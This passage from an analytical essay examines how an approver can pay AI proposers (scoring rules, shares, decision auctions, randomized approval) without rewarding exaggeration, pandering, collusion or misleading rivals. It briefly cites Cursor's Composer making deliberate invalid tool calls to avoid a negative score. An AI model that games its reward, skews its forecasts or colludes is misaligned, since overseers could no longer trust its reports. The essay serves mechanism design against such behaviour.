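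In this version the market is equally likely to end before the reveal or after it. Traders who expect the organizer to flip B unless it turns out to be the tails coin should value the contract at

$$\frac{0.59}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.59} \approx 0.74.$$

So when the market ends before the reveal, the organizer flips B, although A is better. Here the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but a trick coin with a 45% chance of being the heads coin would trade at about 0.62 and also be chosen over A.

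Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that these prices are badly biased. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then someone decides. He would let people who know what the decision maker knows trade in the market, and he would announce the moment of decision just beforehand. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market before each possible date and include "wait" as an option. In another blog post, *Decision Selection Bias*, he says that the two kinds of estimate differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. One remedy there is to roll two dice and let a coin decide if both show one, so that forecasts for that case can't treat the choice as a clue.

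Changing the payment formula doesn't help. Suppose two forecasters agree that B succeeds 96% of the time with a reliable supplier. One thinks it succeeds 32% of the time with an unreliable supplier, and the other thinks it never does, so they put its overall chance at 80% and 72%. Both will forecast 96%, because B never goes ahead with an unreliable supplier. Dynomight proves a general version of this for any payment that refunds the bet when the price ends below a threshold. Asking the forecasters to predict the "effect" of approval doesn't help either if the approver still scores them only on approved plans.

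The Manifold newsletter objects that the coin test is artificial, since real decisions rarely come with exact odds and a scheduled revelation. That seems a fair point about how often the problem arises. Hanson's remedies also look easier to apply to a few AI proposers than to a public market. The approver can give every proposer the documents she has, tell them when she will decide, and then decide based on their forecasts without learning anything new. But she can't share a hunch she hasn't put into words, and if she acts on it, her approval will still be evidence about the outcome.

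### No reward for a better plan

Accuracy pay doesn't encourage a proposer to come up with a better plan, because the average score of an honest forecast depends on how predictable success is, not on how much success brings in. A plan with a 50% chance of 300 earns its proposer the same as A, although it is worth 150 on average.

A better plan can earn its proposer less under forecast scoring. If a proposer raises a plan's chance of bringing in 200 from 30% to 50%, the plan's average value rises from 60 to 100, but the proposer's expected score falls from 0.79 to 0.75. A 1% share of the outcome would have paid the proposer 0.40 more for the same improvement.

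The score does reward some research into plans that already exist. A proposer who finds out for certain whether A will succeed raises its expected score on A from 0.75 to 1. But Hudson's model begins with a fixed list of actions, and Chen and colleagues assume that experts already hold their beliefs and leave out the cost of learning more, so neither paper explains where good plans come from.

In the aid example, the project teams supply plans because they want the funding, which acts as a selection bonus. An approver who adds a similar bonus to the accuracy score, to get AI proposers to look for better plans, also gives B's proposer a reason to exaggerate.

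## Who receives the share when several proposers compete

A share of the outcome rewards a proposer for finding a better plan, and it gives a single adviser no incentive to persuade the approver. When several AI proposers compete, the approver might pay a share only to the one whose plan she chooses, just as a company that invites bids normally pays only the contractor it hires.

Under this winner-only share, with a share of 1%, B's proposer expects 0.96 if the approver chooses B and nothing if she chooses A. Its selection gain is therefore 0.96, compared with 1.00 for A's proposer. B's proposer has almost as strong an incentive to be chosen as A's proposer does, although the approver loses 4 on average by choosing B instead of A.

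The approver can avoid this by giving every proposer 1% of whatever the chosen plan brings in. B's proposer then expects 1.00 if she chooses A and 0.96 if she chooses B. Its selection gain is −0.04, so it is better off if she chooses A. The selection gain for A's proposer is +0.04.

Suppose again that a clever presentation would raise B's chance of approval from 30% to 70%. The presentation would raise the average payoff of B's proposer by $0.4 \times 0.96 = 0.384$ under the winner-only share and lower it by 0.016 under the common share.

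The winner-only share is a little better than a selection bonus, which pays the same for any approved plan, because a proposer gains nothing by winning approval for a plan that is sure to fail. But when two plans are close in quality, the share is nearly the same for both. B's proposer gains 0.96 by winning, which is the −0.04 it would gain under the common share plus 1.00, or 1% of the rival plan's value. Paying only the winner is therefore like adding a selection bonus of 1.00 to the common share.

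A larger winner-only share increases the incentive to persuade the approver. At 10%, winning is worth 9.60 to B's proposer. A larger common share reduces that incentive. At 10%, B's proposer would have a reason to mislead the approver only if it valued winning for its own sake at more than 0.40.

### Exaggeration when only the winner buys shares

The approver might hope that selling shares at a rising price would keep the claims honest. Under the rule described earlier, in units of 100, a proposer who claims an average of $m$ for a plan that is really worth $\mu$ expects $m\mu - m^2/2$. If B's proposer honestly claims 0.96, it loses to A and earns nothing. If it claims 1.1, it wins and expects

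$$1.1 \times 0.96 - \frac{1.1^2}{2} = 0.451.$$

An honest claim would have earned the proposer 0.461 if the approver had still chosen B. Exaggerating lowers its payoff by only 0.010, while losing the contest would leave it with nothing.

A's proposer can exaggerate too. Everyone knows B never brings in more than 120, so B's proposer can't credibly claim more than 1.2. A's proposer needs to claim only slightly more than that to win, and it still expects about 0.48. The approver gets the better plan but believes it is worth over 120 on average. If nobody knew the plans' possible payoffs, the claims could rise to almost twice the true values before exaggerating stopped being profitable.

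The problem disappears if every proposer holds priced shares in whichever plan the approver chooses. B's proposer then expects 0.500 if it values A honestly and the approver chooses A, but at most 0.461 if she chooses B.

### Paying everyone from the same outcome

Oesterheld and Conitzer show how to pay several experts this way when each knows something the others don't. They assume that everyone agrees on what each piece of information would imply for the plans. The approver asks each expert to reveal its information and name the best plan for every combination of information the others might report. She then looks up the plan each expert named for what the others did report, which gives her one recommendation per expert. She chooses among these, for example by majority vote, and pays every expert according to the same outcome, using a proper decision scoring rule for each.

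Honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that only A's proposer knows that A succeeds half the time, and only B's proposer knows that B succeeds 80% of the time. If both report these probabilities, both recommendations are A, and a 1% share pays each proposer 1.00 on average. If B's proposer claims 85% instead, both recommendations are B, and the share pays each proposer 0.96 on average.

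This guarantee applies only if a proposer expects the others to be honest. If B's proposer suspects that A's proposer has overstated A, it may exaggerate B to correct the approver's choice, and it may be wrong that her choice needs correcting.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove a result in the other direction. If the other experts' reports leave at least a small probability that one expert's information could point to any plan and any outcome, then a scheme that keeps honesty an equilibrium must pay that expert by a proper decision scoring rule, and therefore in shares.

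So no expert may profit from the project's failure. This matters for Drexler's open agency, which relies on independent critics. A critic paid through a bet against the plan it criticizes, like a short seller who exposes a weak company, would gain if the approver chose a worse plan. With a stake of −1%, it expects −1.00 if she chooses A and −0.96 if she chooses B, so it prefers B, and it would prefer a plan sure to fail over either. A critic with a positive share earns more when it steers her away from a bad plan toward a better one.

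An expert whose report can't affect the decision is an exception. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the principal always follows one expert's recommendation when it offers one. She can then pay a second expert the Brier score for predicting the result, because the second expert's report can't lead her to choose a plan that is easier to predict.

### Why pay can't follow influence

In an ordinary betting market, a trader who moves the price of an event from 0.5 to 0.1 earns a lot if 0.1 is right, while a trader who agrees with the market earns nothing on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer's results generally rule out rewarding proposers in the same way.

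Suppose a proposer could discover either that A is worth 110 on average instead of 100, or that A is sure to fail and a plan everyone had dismissed is worth 110. The first discovery doesn't improve the approver's result, because she would have chosen A anyway. The second saves her from a plan that would have brought in nothing. Either way, she carries out a plan worth 110, and a 1% share pays the proposer 1.10. As with a single adviser, equally valuable plans have to pay the same.

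Even a proposer with nothing useful to add earns 1% of a successful project, unless the approver expected little from it and set its stake lower in advance.

### Free-riding

A common share also pays each proposer for work that the others do, which encourages what economists call free-riding. In the earlier example, investigating whether A will succeed raises the approver's average from 100 to 148. With a common share of 1%, each of the two proposers expects an extra 0.48 if somebody investigates. If the work costs 0.60, neither will do it, although together they would gain 0.96 and the approver would gain far more. If it costs 0.30, each would rather leave it to the other.

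In their work on minimum-regret contracts, Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate how much an approver can lose by paying experts out of a project's profit. They compare what she keeps with what she would have kept if she had known what the experts could find out and at what cost, and had only reimbursed their costs. With $n$ experts, she gets the best guarantee by paying each of them $1/(n+1)$ of the profit, which leaves her the same fraction. Even then she can fall short of that benchmark by up to $n/(n+1)$ of the profit, which is half with one expert and four fifths with four.

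Two opposite cases set this limit. With four experts each receiving a fifth of the profit, the approver gives away four fifths, which is wasted if the information costs them nothing. If instead one expert could find out everything she needs at a cost slightly above a fifth of the profit, its share wouldn't cover the cost. It would do nothing, and she would lose a project that could have left her almost four fifths of the profit. Larger shares would worsen the first case, and smaller shares the second. Asking the experts for forecasts as well as recommendations doesn't improve the guarantee.

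The approver can do somewhat better if she knows more, for example that four experts could all find the same things at the same cost and that each finding is either indispensable or redundant. The best scheme then gives them about 32%, 16%, 11% and 8% of the profit, and the worst shortfall is 68% instead of 80%. These identical experts get unequal shares because the approver needs a few of them to have enough at stake to acquire costly information, and giving everyone that much would take too much of the profit.

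An approver who uses training reward can increase it until it outweighs the effort of the work, but this doesn't remove every bad equilibrium. If a plan is worth pursuing only after two proposers have each checked a different part of it, neither gains by checking alone. Both doing nothing is then an equilibrium, however large their shares.

Another drawback of training on a common share is that when the approver carries out A and it succeeds, B's proposer receives the same reward whether its plan was thoughtful or careless. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey of the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, describes a remedy called the difference reward, which rewards each agent for what it adds to the team's result. With a 1% share, A's proposer would get 0.04, because the approver would have chosen B without A, and B's proposer would get nothing. The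 approver can't observe what B would have brought in, but she can ask B's proposer to bid.

### Auctioning the decision

In a decision auction, proposers bid for the right to have their plans carried out. In the version that suits this example, the highest bidder's plan is carried out. That bidder receives 1% of the realized value and pays the second-highest bid. The other proposers pay and receive nothing.

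If both proposers bid what the 1% is worth to them, A's proposer bids 1.00 and B's bids 0.96. A's proposer wins, pays 0.96 and expects a profit of 0.04. If B's proposer bids 1.10, it wins, pays 1.00 and receives 0.96 on average, so it expects to lose 0.04. Each proposer's expected gain or loss from being selected is the same as under the common share. Here the winner pays for the rival plan that the approver gave up, whereas under the common share it would lose its own stake in that plan.

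Bidding honestly is best because the proposer's bid decides only whether it wins, and the rival's bid sets the price. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the example of an item worth 10 to a bidder whose strongest rival bids 7. An honest bid wins and earns a profit of 3. If winners paid their own bids, an honest bid would earn no profit, so bidders would bid less than the item was worth to them. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each would bid half its value.

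The auction costs the approver 0.04 on average, while two proposers with common shares of 1% cost her 2.00. The auction also rewards a proposer fully for improving its own plan. If A's proposer investigates, half the time it learns that A will succeed, bids 2.00, pays 0.96 and earns 1.04. Otherwise it bids nothing. Its average profit rises from 0.04 to 0.52. This gain of 0.48 is the full amount that the investigation adds to the value of a 1% share.

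*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) uses auctions like this inside a single AI system. It builds an agent out of many simpler ones that bid for the right to take the next action. The winner pays the second-highest bid, collects any reward that follows and then receives the next winner's payment. Honest bids form a Nash equilibrium in which the system as a whole behaves optimally. Chang and colleagues also give each agent an identical copy that makes the same bid, so the price equals the winner's own valuation. An approver who did this would learn that A's proposer values its share at 1.00, but the proposer would make no profit and so would have no reason to look for a better plan.

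### What the auction leaves out

The auction pays A's proposer for the difference its plan makes, which seems to be what Oesterheld and Conitzer prove impossible. It can do this because each proposer here knows only about its own plan, while their theorem covers experts whose information might bear on any plan.

When proposers know about each other's plans, the worse plan can win the auction. Suppose A's proposer learns that B's supplier is reliable, so B succeeds 96% of the time and is worth 115.2 on average. B's proposer doesn't know this and bids 0.96. If A's proposer keeps quiet, it wins and earns 0.04. If it speaks up, B's proposer bids 1.152 and wins. Under a common share, A's proposer would speak up, because its expected pay would rise from 1.00 to 1.152.

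It could also try to mislead B's proposer. If it convinced B's proposer that B was worth only 50, it would win at a price of 0.50 and expect a profit of 0.50. The auction removes the incentive to persuade the approver but creates one to mislead a rival.

Honest mistakes can also decide who wins. *On Impact Certificates*, an essay on markets for the credit for good deeds, points out that the biggest optimist can win a decision auction. Suppose ten proposers have plans that are all worth 100, and each estimates its own plan with a typical error of 20. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will be about 131 on average and the second-highest about 120. If they all bid their estimates, the winner would pay about 1.20 for a share worth 1.00. The essay describes this as partly an advantage, because the optimist gets a chance to prove itself right or lose money, whereas if a plan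 is never tried, nobody finds out whether the market was wrong about it. A proposer that knows its estimates are unreliable should bid below its estimate.

The guarantee of honest bidding also assumes that proposers care only about the current auction. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) states this condition for language models that bid for steps in a shared task. Proposers that meet repeatedly could take turns bidding low. If B's proposer bid nothing, A's proposer would expect 1.00 instead of 0.04, and it could then bid nothing in the next auction. This seems a serious possibility when the proposers are copies of the same model.

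### When the proposer doesn't share the losses

Overbidding is unprofitable only if the proposer bears the loss when its proposal fails. When B's proposer wins by bidding 1.10, it makes 0.20 if B succeeds and loses 1.00 if B fails. If its pay cannot fall below zero, it expects to gain $0.8 \times 0.20 = 0.16$ by overbidding.

Some AI systems charge their agents for bad bids. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents hold wealth, the highest bidder pays its bid to control the next step, and agents that lead the system into unproductive states lose wealth. Chang and colleagues describe a 1990s design that removed agents that had gone broke. A negative training reward could serve the same purpose, as long as the proposer can't escape it as Cursor's Composer did.

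Shares in general can reward a proposer for a plan that loses money on average if the proposer doesn't bear losses. Suppose plan C has a 10% chance of bringing in 300 and a 90% chance of losing 100, so it loses 60 on average. A proposer with 1% of the gains and losses expects −0.60 from C. If it has 1% of the gains and none of the losses, it expects +0.30.

A common share of the gains but not the losses doesn't solve this. If the only alternative to C is to do nothing, every proposer wants the approver to choose C. If A is also available, they prefer A, which pays each of them 1.00. But they would all prefer a larger gamble to A if it had a 10% chance of bringing in 1,500 and a 90% chance of losing 200. That gamble loses 30 on average, yet it pays each proposer 1.50 on average.

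Oesterheld and Conitzer note that fixed shares don't work for experts whom the law or the contract protects from losses. They see less difficulty when the approver can always choose an option worth zero, because an honest expert then expects her chosen plan to be worth at least zero. That may give the expert reason to accept the contract, but a proposer that shares only the gains could still recommend C.

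Adding a constant to the payments works here as it does for a single adviser, and an extra 1.00 would cover the worst result of C. But the approver has to pay the constant to every proposer, whatever she chooses. If only the winner receives it, it is a selection bonus, and C's proposer expects $-0.60 + 1.00 = 0.40$ from a plan that costs the approver 60.

### Advisers who get nothing if the approver chooses nothing

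A proposer that shares losses may still push for a plan that isn't worth carrying out. Suppose the approver could make 98 by putting her money elsewhere, which is less than A brings in on average but more than B does. If A isn't available and only approved plans pay a share, B's proposer expects 0.96 from approval and nothing otherwise, so it has an incentive to persuade her to give up the 98.

In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser in this position. The adviser values every project exactly as the approver does, but it gets nothing if she rejects them all, while she still has an outside option. They find that the adviser favors particular projects, sometimes at its own expense, rather than overselling projects in general.

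In their example, the first project is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the second is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. The adviser knows the actual values, and the approver doesn't. Suppose her outside option is worth 5.2. If the adviser always recommended the better project, a recommendation of the first would mean that it was worth 7, so she would accept. A recommendation of the second would mean that the first was worth 1, but the second would still be worth only 5 on average, so she would refuse.

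If the adviser's recommendations of the second project were always rejected, it would recommend the first one every time, and the approver would then have no reason to trust the adviser. In the equilibrium that Che and colleagues describe, the adviser and the approver both compromise. When the projects are worth 1 and 4, the adviser recommends the first with a probability of one third, although the second is better for both the adviser and the approver. As a result, the second project is worth 5.2 on average when the adviser recommends it, the same as the outside option, and the approver accepts it a quarter of the time. The adviser is willing to recommend either project because a quarter of 4 equals the 1 it would get for certain from the first.

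The adviser leans toward the first project because it looks better once someone has picked it as the winner, even though the second is worth more on average. Che and colleagues call this pandering. A better outside option can also leave the approver worse off. She averages 6 when the option is worth less than 5, but only 5.75 when it is worth 5.2. If it is worth more than 5.5, no recommendation can persuade her.

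She can limit the damage by committing in advance. If she lets the adviser choose, she averages 6. If she promises to always accept the first project and to accept the second slightly more than a quarter of the time, the adviser recommends honestly and she averages about 6.08. This requires her to keep a promise she may regret after hearing the recommendation. In the more general version of the model, even the best promise leaves some pandering.

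Che and colleagues exclude payments, but payments give the approver a simpler remedy. She can treat "choose nothing" as one of the plans and pay the common share on that too. In the example with 98, B's proposer would receive 0.98 if the approver put her money elsewhere, so its selection gain would be −0.02. For this, the approver has to know what her alternative brings in. She can measure that if she takes the alternative, but otherwise she has to estimate it.

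Winner-only shares can cause pandering even when the approver is sure to choose something. The proposer gets nothing if a rival's plan is chosen, just as the adviser in Che and colleagues' model gets nothing from the outside option. Suppose a proposer with a 1% share has drafted a plan worth 110 with a 50% chance of approval and a plan worth 96 with a 70% chance. It expects 0.55 from the better plan and 0.672 from the other, so it submits the worse plan, which the approver is more likely to approve.

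### Rivalry that improves the plans

The strongest argument for paying only the winner is that people who want to win may work harder on their plans. *Competitive Policy Entrepreneurship* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2013) models two political factions that want policy to move in opposite directions. Each drafts a policy and decides how much to spend on its quality, which everyone values. A decision maker whose preferences lie between theirs then picks the draft he likes best, or neither. He can't pay the factions or promise them anything.

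A faction values quality less than the effort of producing it, so it invests in quality only to improve its chance of winning. A single faction would offer just enough quality to make its draft acceptable and use the rest of its advantage to move policy in its own direction. With two factions, the decision maker gains from their investments. In equilibrium, more extreme drafts are also better for him, because factions have to compensate him for them with more quality. Even when one faction almost always wins, the threat of competition makes its proposals better for him.

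*Policy Contests* (Hirsch 2016), an early draft of a more general model, adds a selection bonus, which is a prize for winning whatever the policy. In the symmetric case, a larger prize makes both sides put in more effort without making their proposals more extreme. This helps the decision maker if the effort improves the proposal, but not if it works like campaign advertising, which changes his choice without making him better off.

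In both models, the decision maker responds to quality he can see. An approver who has to rely on the proposers' descriptions is in a weaker position. Suppose B's proposer can either improve B so that it is worth 101 on average, making it the best plan, or leave B unchanged and convince the approver that it is worth 101. If the proposer does neither, the approver chooses A. The table shows how much each option would add to the proposer's expected pay, before subtracting the cost of the work.

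| Scheme | B really improves to 101 | B only appears to be worth 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bonus of 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% winner-only share | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| 1% common share | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Decision auction for 1% | 0.01 | −0.04 |

The winner-only share pays B's proposer 1.01 for an improvement worth only 1 to the approver, while the common share and the auction pay it 0.01. This strong incentive can help when improving B takes the proposer little work and the approver can tell whether B has really improved. If she can't tell, the winner-only share pays only 0.05 more for improving B than for pretending to, so the proposer will pretend whenever pretending saves it more than 0.05 in work.

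## Forecasts that are scored only if the plan is carried out

Scoring forecasts has a similar weakness to paying only the winner, because rejected plans produce no results to check their forecasts against. The simplest response is executed-only scoring, where the approver scores a forecast if she carries out the plan and pays nothing otherwise. Hanson's called-off bets work the same way.

Suppose each proposer forecasts only its own plan. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast of A earns 0.75 on average if the approver carries out A, and an honest forecast of B earns 0.84 if she carries out B. A rejected proposer gets nothing, so these amounts are also the selection gains. Both proposers gain from being chosen, and B's proposer gains slightly more, even though B is the worse plan, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

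If both proposers are honest, the approver chooses A and B's proposer earns nothing. If B's proposer claims a 90% chance of success, B appears to be worth 108 and the approver chooses it. The exaggeration lowers the proposer's average score by $0.1^2 = 0.01$, but the proposer still earns 0.83 on average instead of nothing.

If a proposer earns a separate bonus for having its plan selected, the approver can scale up the forecast score until lying loses the proposer more than the bonus is worth. That doesn't work here because the proposer is scored only if the plan is carried out, so scaling up the score also scales up the reward for being selected. Multiplying every score by 100 raises what the proposer loses by lying from 0.01 to 1, but it also raises what the proposer gains from 0.83 to 83.

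Nothing stops the claims from rising further. A proposer who claims certainty scores 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the average score equals the plan's true chance of success. Any proposer whose plan has some chance of succeeding would rather claim certainty than lose. In this example the better plan still wins, because everyone knows B never brings in more than 120, and A's proposer can beat that by claiming 61%. But suppose a third plan has a 10% chance of bringing in 300 and otherwise brings in nothing, so it is worth 30 on average. A can't appear to be worth more than 200, so the third proposer can claim a 67% chance, win, and earn about 0.59 on average.

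Executed-only scoring rewards a real improvement slightly more than a pretended one. If B's proposer raises B's value to 101, the proposer wins and earns 0.867 on average. If it only claims that B is worth 101, it earns 0.838. This difference of 0.03 is even smaller than the 0.05 difference under a 1% winner-only share.

### Scores below zero

Many accuracy scores are zero for a perfect forecast and negative for anything else. If the approver pays $-(q-o)^2$, an honest forecast earns −0.25 on average for A and −0.16 for B, while a rejected proposer gets zero, so neither proposer wants to be chosen. A's proposer can claim a 47% chance of success, which makes A look worth 94, so that the approver chooses B instead. She never learns that the claim was too low, because she doesn't try A. B's proposer has the same motive, so each may try to sound worse than the other. Composer's deliberate invalid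 tool calls similarly turned a likely negative score into no score.

If a positive score makes proposers too eager and a negative one makes them too reluctant, there might be a level in between that makes them indifferent. Suppose the approver adds a constant $k$ to the quadratic score of whichever plan she carries out. The selection gain of a plan with chance $p$ is then

$$1 - p(1-p) + k.$$

The proposer's gain from being chosen is zero for A when $k = -0.75$ and for B when $k = -0.84$. If $k = -0.75$ is used for both plans, B's proposer still gains 0.09 by being chosen, and if $k = -0.84$ is used, A's proposer loses 0.09. One constant can make the gain zero for two plans only if their chances of success are the same or add up to 100%.

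No strictly proper scoring rule gives every plan a selection gain of zero. That would require the graph of an honest forecaster's average score against the true probability to be flat, and under any such rule it curves upward. Adding a constant to the score only raises or lowers the graph.

The approver could set a different constant for each plan, but the right one depends on the plan's true chance of success, which is what she is asking about. She could instead use the forecast to refund the loss that an honest forecaster would expect, so that the payment is $q(1-q) - (q-o)^2$. An honest forecast then earns zero on average for every plan, but B's proposer can earn an average of 0.045 by claiming 65%. The refund is largest for a forecast of 50%, so it pulls forecasts toward 50%.

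### Following the highest forecast

In their 2010 paper on decision markets, Othman and Sandholm study a single expert who forecasts each option's chance of success for a decision maker. The decision maker always takes the option with the highest forecast and scores only that forecast.

In their example, the expert believes that one option succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. Suppose it receives 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. If it reports both probabilities honestly, the decision maker takes the first option and the expert earns about 0.70 on average. If it instead claims that the first option has only a 10% chance, the decision maker takes the second, and the expert earns about 0.756 on average. The expert is not penalized for the lie because the first option is never tried, so its forecast for that option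 is never scored.

Under any symmetric scoring rule, an expert can earn more when the decision maker picks a worse option. A rule is symmetric if success and failure are interchangeable, so that a 25% forecast earns as much after a failure as a 75% forecast earns after a success. The quadratic and logarithmic scores both have this property. An honest expert therefore expects the same score from an option with a 25% chance of success as from one with a 75% chance. The graph of the expected score against the chance of success is symmetric around 50% and bends upward, so its lowest point is at 50%. The expert thus expects to earn more from a 25% option than from a 50% one, although the decision maker prefers the 50% option.

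The rule that does work treats success and failure differently. If the expert forecasts a probability $p$ for the option that the decision maker takes, it receives $2p - p^2$ after a success and $-p^2$ after a failure. With $o$ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, both cases fit one formula:

$$2p\,o - p^2.$$

This equals the quadratic score plus the lump sum for success described earlier, minus 1. An honest expert earns $p^2$ on average, so in the example above they earn 0.25 from the first option and 0.0625 from the second.

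### The share inside the working rule

This accuracy score is also a purchase, in which the expert pays a total of $p^2$ for $2p$ contracts that each pay 1 if the option succeeds. Apart from the scale, this is the sale of shares at a rising price described earlier, with success as the thing of value. Oesterheld and Conitzer later proved that every proper payment for a followed recommendation has this form.

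Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, extend the rule to outcomes of any value. If $u(o)$ is the value of the outcome and $U$ is the average value that the expert's forecast implies, the payment is

$$2U\,u(o) - U^2.$$

In units of 100, an expert who honestly forecasts A receives 3 if A succeeds and −1 if it fails, for an average of 1. B would earn the expert 0.92. These payments are exactly double those under the rising-price rule.

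Chen and Kash also claim that this rule strictly rewards an honest forecast of every outcome of the chosen option. That is true when there are two outcomes, but with three or more, the payment depends on the forecast only through its average, $U$. The false forecast of A from earlier, which got the average right and the risks wrong, earns as much as the true one. So the approver is again paying for results, and she learns no more about the risks than she would by selling shares.

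Plans that can lose money create another problem. A plan that loses 200 on average has $U = -2$, so an honest forecast of it earns 4, more than A does. A forecaster could therefore disparage every other plan until the losing one looked best to the approver. The approver can prevent this by measuring value from the worst possible result, so that no plan has a negative average.

### Forecasters who correct each other

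The organizer of a decision market often pays each forecaster for how much it improves on the previous forecast. This avoids paying several forecasters for the same information, but it also gives them a new reason to influence the decision, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows.

A company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, the solar forecast is never scored, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert earns an average of 2/9 for the correction.

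The expert is honest about the plan that goes ahead but lies about the other one, despite knowing it is better. The company makes the same investment it would have made without consulting the expert.

Asymmetric rules don't fix this. In a second example from Othman and Sandholm, which Chen and Kash retell, the payment is $2po - p^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the option succeeds and 0 if it fails. The market gives two options chances of 0.80 and 0.30. A trader agrees about the first but thinks the second has a chance of 0.75. If it were the only forecaster, it would expect 0.64 from the first option and 0.5625 from the second, so it would recommend the first. But the market subtracts what the old forecasts would have earned, which is 0.64 and 0.36 on average. The trader therefore expects nothing from the first option and about 0.20 from the second, so it claims that the second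 has a chance of 0.81 to get it chosen. With that exaggeration, the formula gives expected earnings of 0.199, although Chen and Kash give about 0.15.

The trader risks nothing, because it neither gains nor loses if the first option goes ahead after all. A later trader with the same beliefs earns nothing by moving the forecast back to 0.75, so the mistake may last. Othman and Sandholm prove that no scoring rule prevents such manipulation in a market when the decision maker always follows the highest forecast. They suggest choosing a rule that keeps the incentive to manipulate small.

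Chen and Kash discuss a few ways around the problem. A trader who is confident that others will correct the final forecasts has no reason to distort them, because the distortion can't change the decision. The organizer could also pay traders for their whole forecasts instead of only the improvement they make, but the cost grows with every trader paid this way. That is a serious objection for a public market but a much weaker one for an approver with two or three AI proposers. If the approver paid for whole forecasts under the asymmetric rule, each proposer would hold priced shares in the chosen plan, which amounts to a common share.

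### Giving every plan a chance

An approver who wants full forecasts for every plan cannot always choose the plan with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty only if every plan has a positive chance of being carried out, whatever the forecasts.

Suppose that after some set of final forecasts the approver would never carry out plan B. Two experts agree about every other plan, but one gives B an 80% chance of success and the other gives it 20%. As long as those final forecasts stand, B is never carried out, so both experts expect the same pay from any given report, and the best report for one is also best for the other. But their honest reports would differ, so honesty can't be the single best choice for both.

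The condition is also sufficient, and the payment that goes with it is simple. In randomized approval, the approver assigns each plan a known chance, lets a random draw decide, and divides the score for the chosen plan by the chance it had. If B's chance is $c$, its proposer's average pay for an honest forecast is

$$c \times \frac{0.84}{c} + (1-c) \times 0 = 0.84.$$

The chance cancels out.

| Chance that B goes ahead | Honest forecast: pay if B succeeds | Honest forecast: pay if B fails | Average pay, honest | Average pay, claiming 90% |
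|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1.92 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 9.60 | 3.60 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 96.00 | 36.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Claiming 90% instead of 80% may raise B's chance of being carried out from 10% to 90%, but it still lowers the proposer's expected score by 0.01. The proposer gains nothing from the higher chance, so it has no reason to persuade the approver to favor B.

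The selection gain is still large. If B has a 10% chance, its proposer expects 8.40 if the draw picks B and nothing if it doesn't. This gives the proposer no reason to argue for a higher chance, because any increase in the chance shrinks the payment in proportion. But the selection gain does motivate a proposer who can influence the draw itself or persuade the approver to overrule it. The approver therefore has to use a source of randomness that the proposers can't influence, and then accept the result.

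Chen and colleagues compare the approver to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing its score by that chance, so that a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded everything.

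The approver doesn't need to announce her rule for using the forecasts to set each plan's chance of being chosen. She can read the forecasts, set the chances, and then draw a plan. The forecasters only have to trust that every plan will have some chance of being chosen and that she will divide the score by the chance she actually gave the chosen plan.

Choosing between options at random doesn't ensure honest forecasts unless the payment rule is also right. Chen and Kash give an example in which the decision maker chooses each of two options with probability proportional to its forecast chance of success, and uses a score that makes a single expert report honestly. In a market with forecasts of 0.80 and 0.70, a trader who agrees with both forecasts can earn about 0.005 by changing both to 0.75. The next trader has no reason to change them back, so the decision maker learns nothing about which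 option is better.

Dividing the score by the chance that the plan is carried out also solves part of the problem with conditional forecasts that Dynomight raised. In the earlier example, B succeeds 96% of the time with a reliable supplier and 32% of the time with an unreliable one, and the approver meets the supplier before she decides. Suppose she gives B a 90% chance after a good meeting and a 10% chance after a bad one. If she scored the forecast whenever B went ahead, the honest forecast would be about 94%, because B mostly goes ahead after good meetings. If she divides by the chance she used, each bad case that goes ahead counts nine times as much as a good one, which exactly offsets B going ahead a ninth as often after a bad meeting. The honest forecast is then 80%, B's overall chance of success. Dynomight's proof that no payment can fix the bias covers refunded bets, where the cases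 that were called off never enter the score, whereas here B sometimes goes ahead after a bad meeting and is scored.

The same scheme works with contracts instead of scores. In *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021), a contract on B pays $1/c$ if B goes ahead and succeeds, where $c$ is the chance that B goes ahead. Buyers get no refund if it doesn't go ahead. If $c$ is 10% and B would succeed 80% of the time, the contract pays 10 in 8% of cases, so it is worth 0.80. It is worth the same if $c$ is 90%. Traders receive the same average pay as under the scoring version, though their individual gains and losses differ. Because they pay in advance, the organizer never has to collect a debt from someone whose forecast was bad.

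### What random approval costs

The approver sometimes has to carry out a plan that she believes is worse. With plans A and B the loss is small, since giving B a 10% chance lowers her average from 100 to 99.6. The loss is larger when one of the plans is dangerous. Giving even a 1% chance to a plan that loses 1,000 on average lowers her average from 100 to 89, because she also gives up the 100 from A when that plan is carried out.

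The approver can strike out dangerous plans on her own judgment before she asks for forecasts. If she strikes them out because of the forecasts, the forecasts for those plans are again scored only if the plans are carried out, and a proposer whose honest forecast would get its plan removed earns more by making the plan sound safer. With a single expert, the theorem allows some forecasts to rule a plan out completely. Chen and colleagues show that these forecasts are isolated cases, each with others arbitrarily close to it that give every plan a chance of being carried out.

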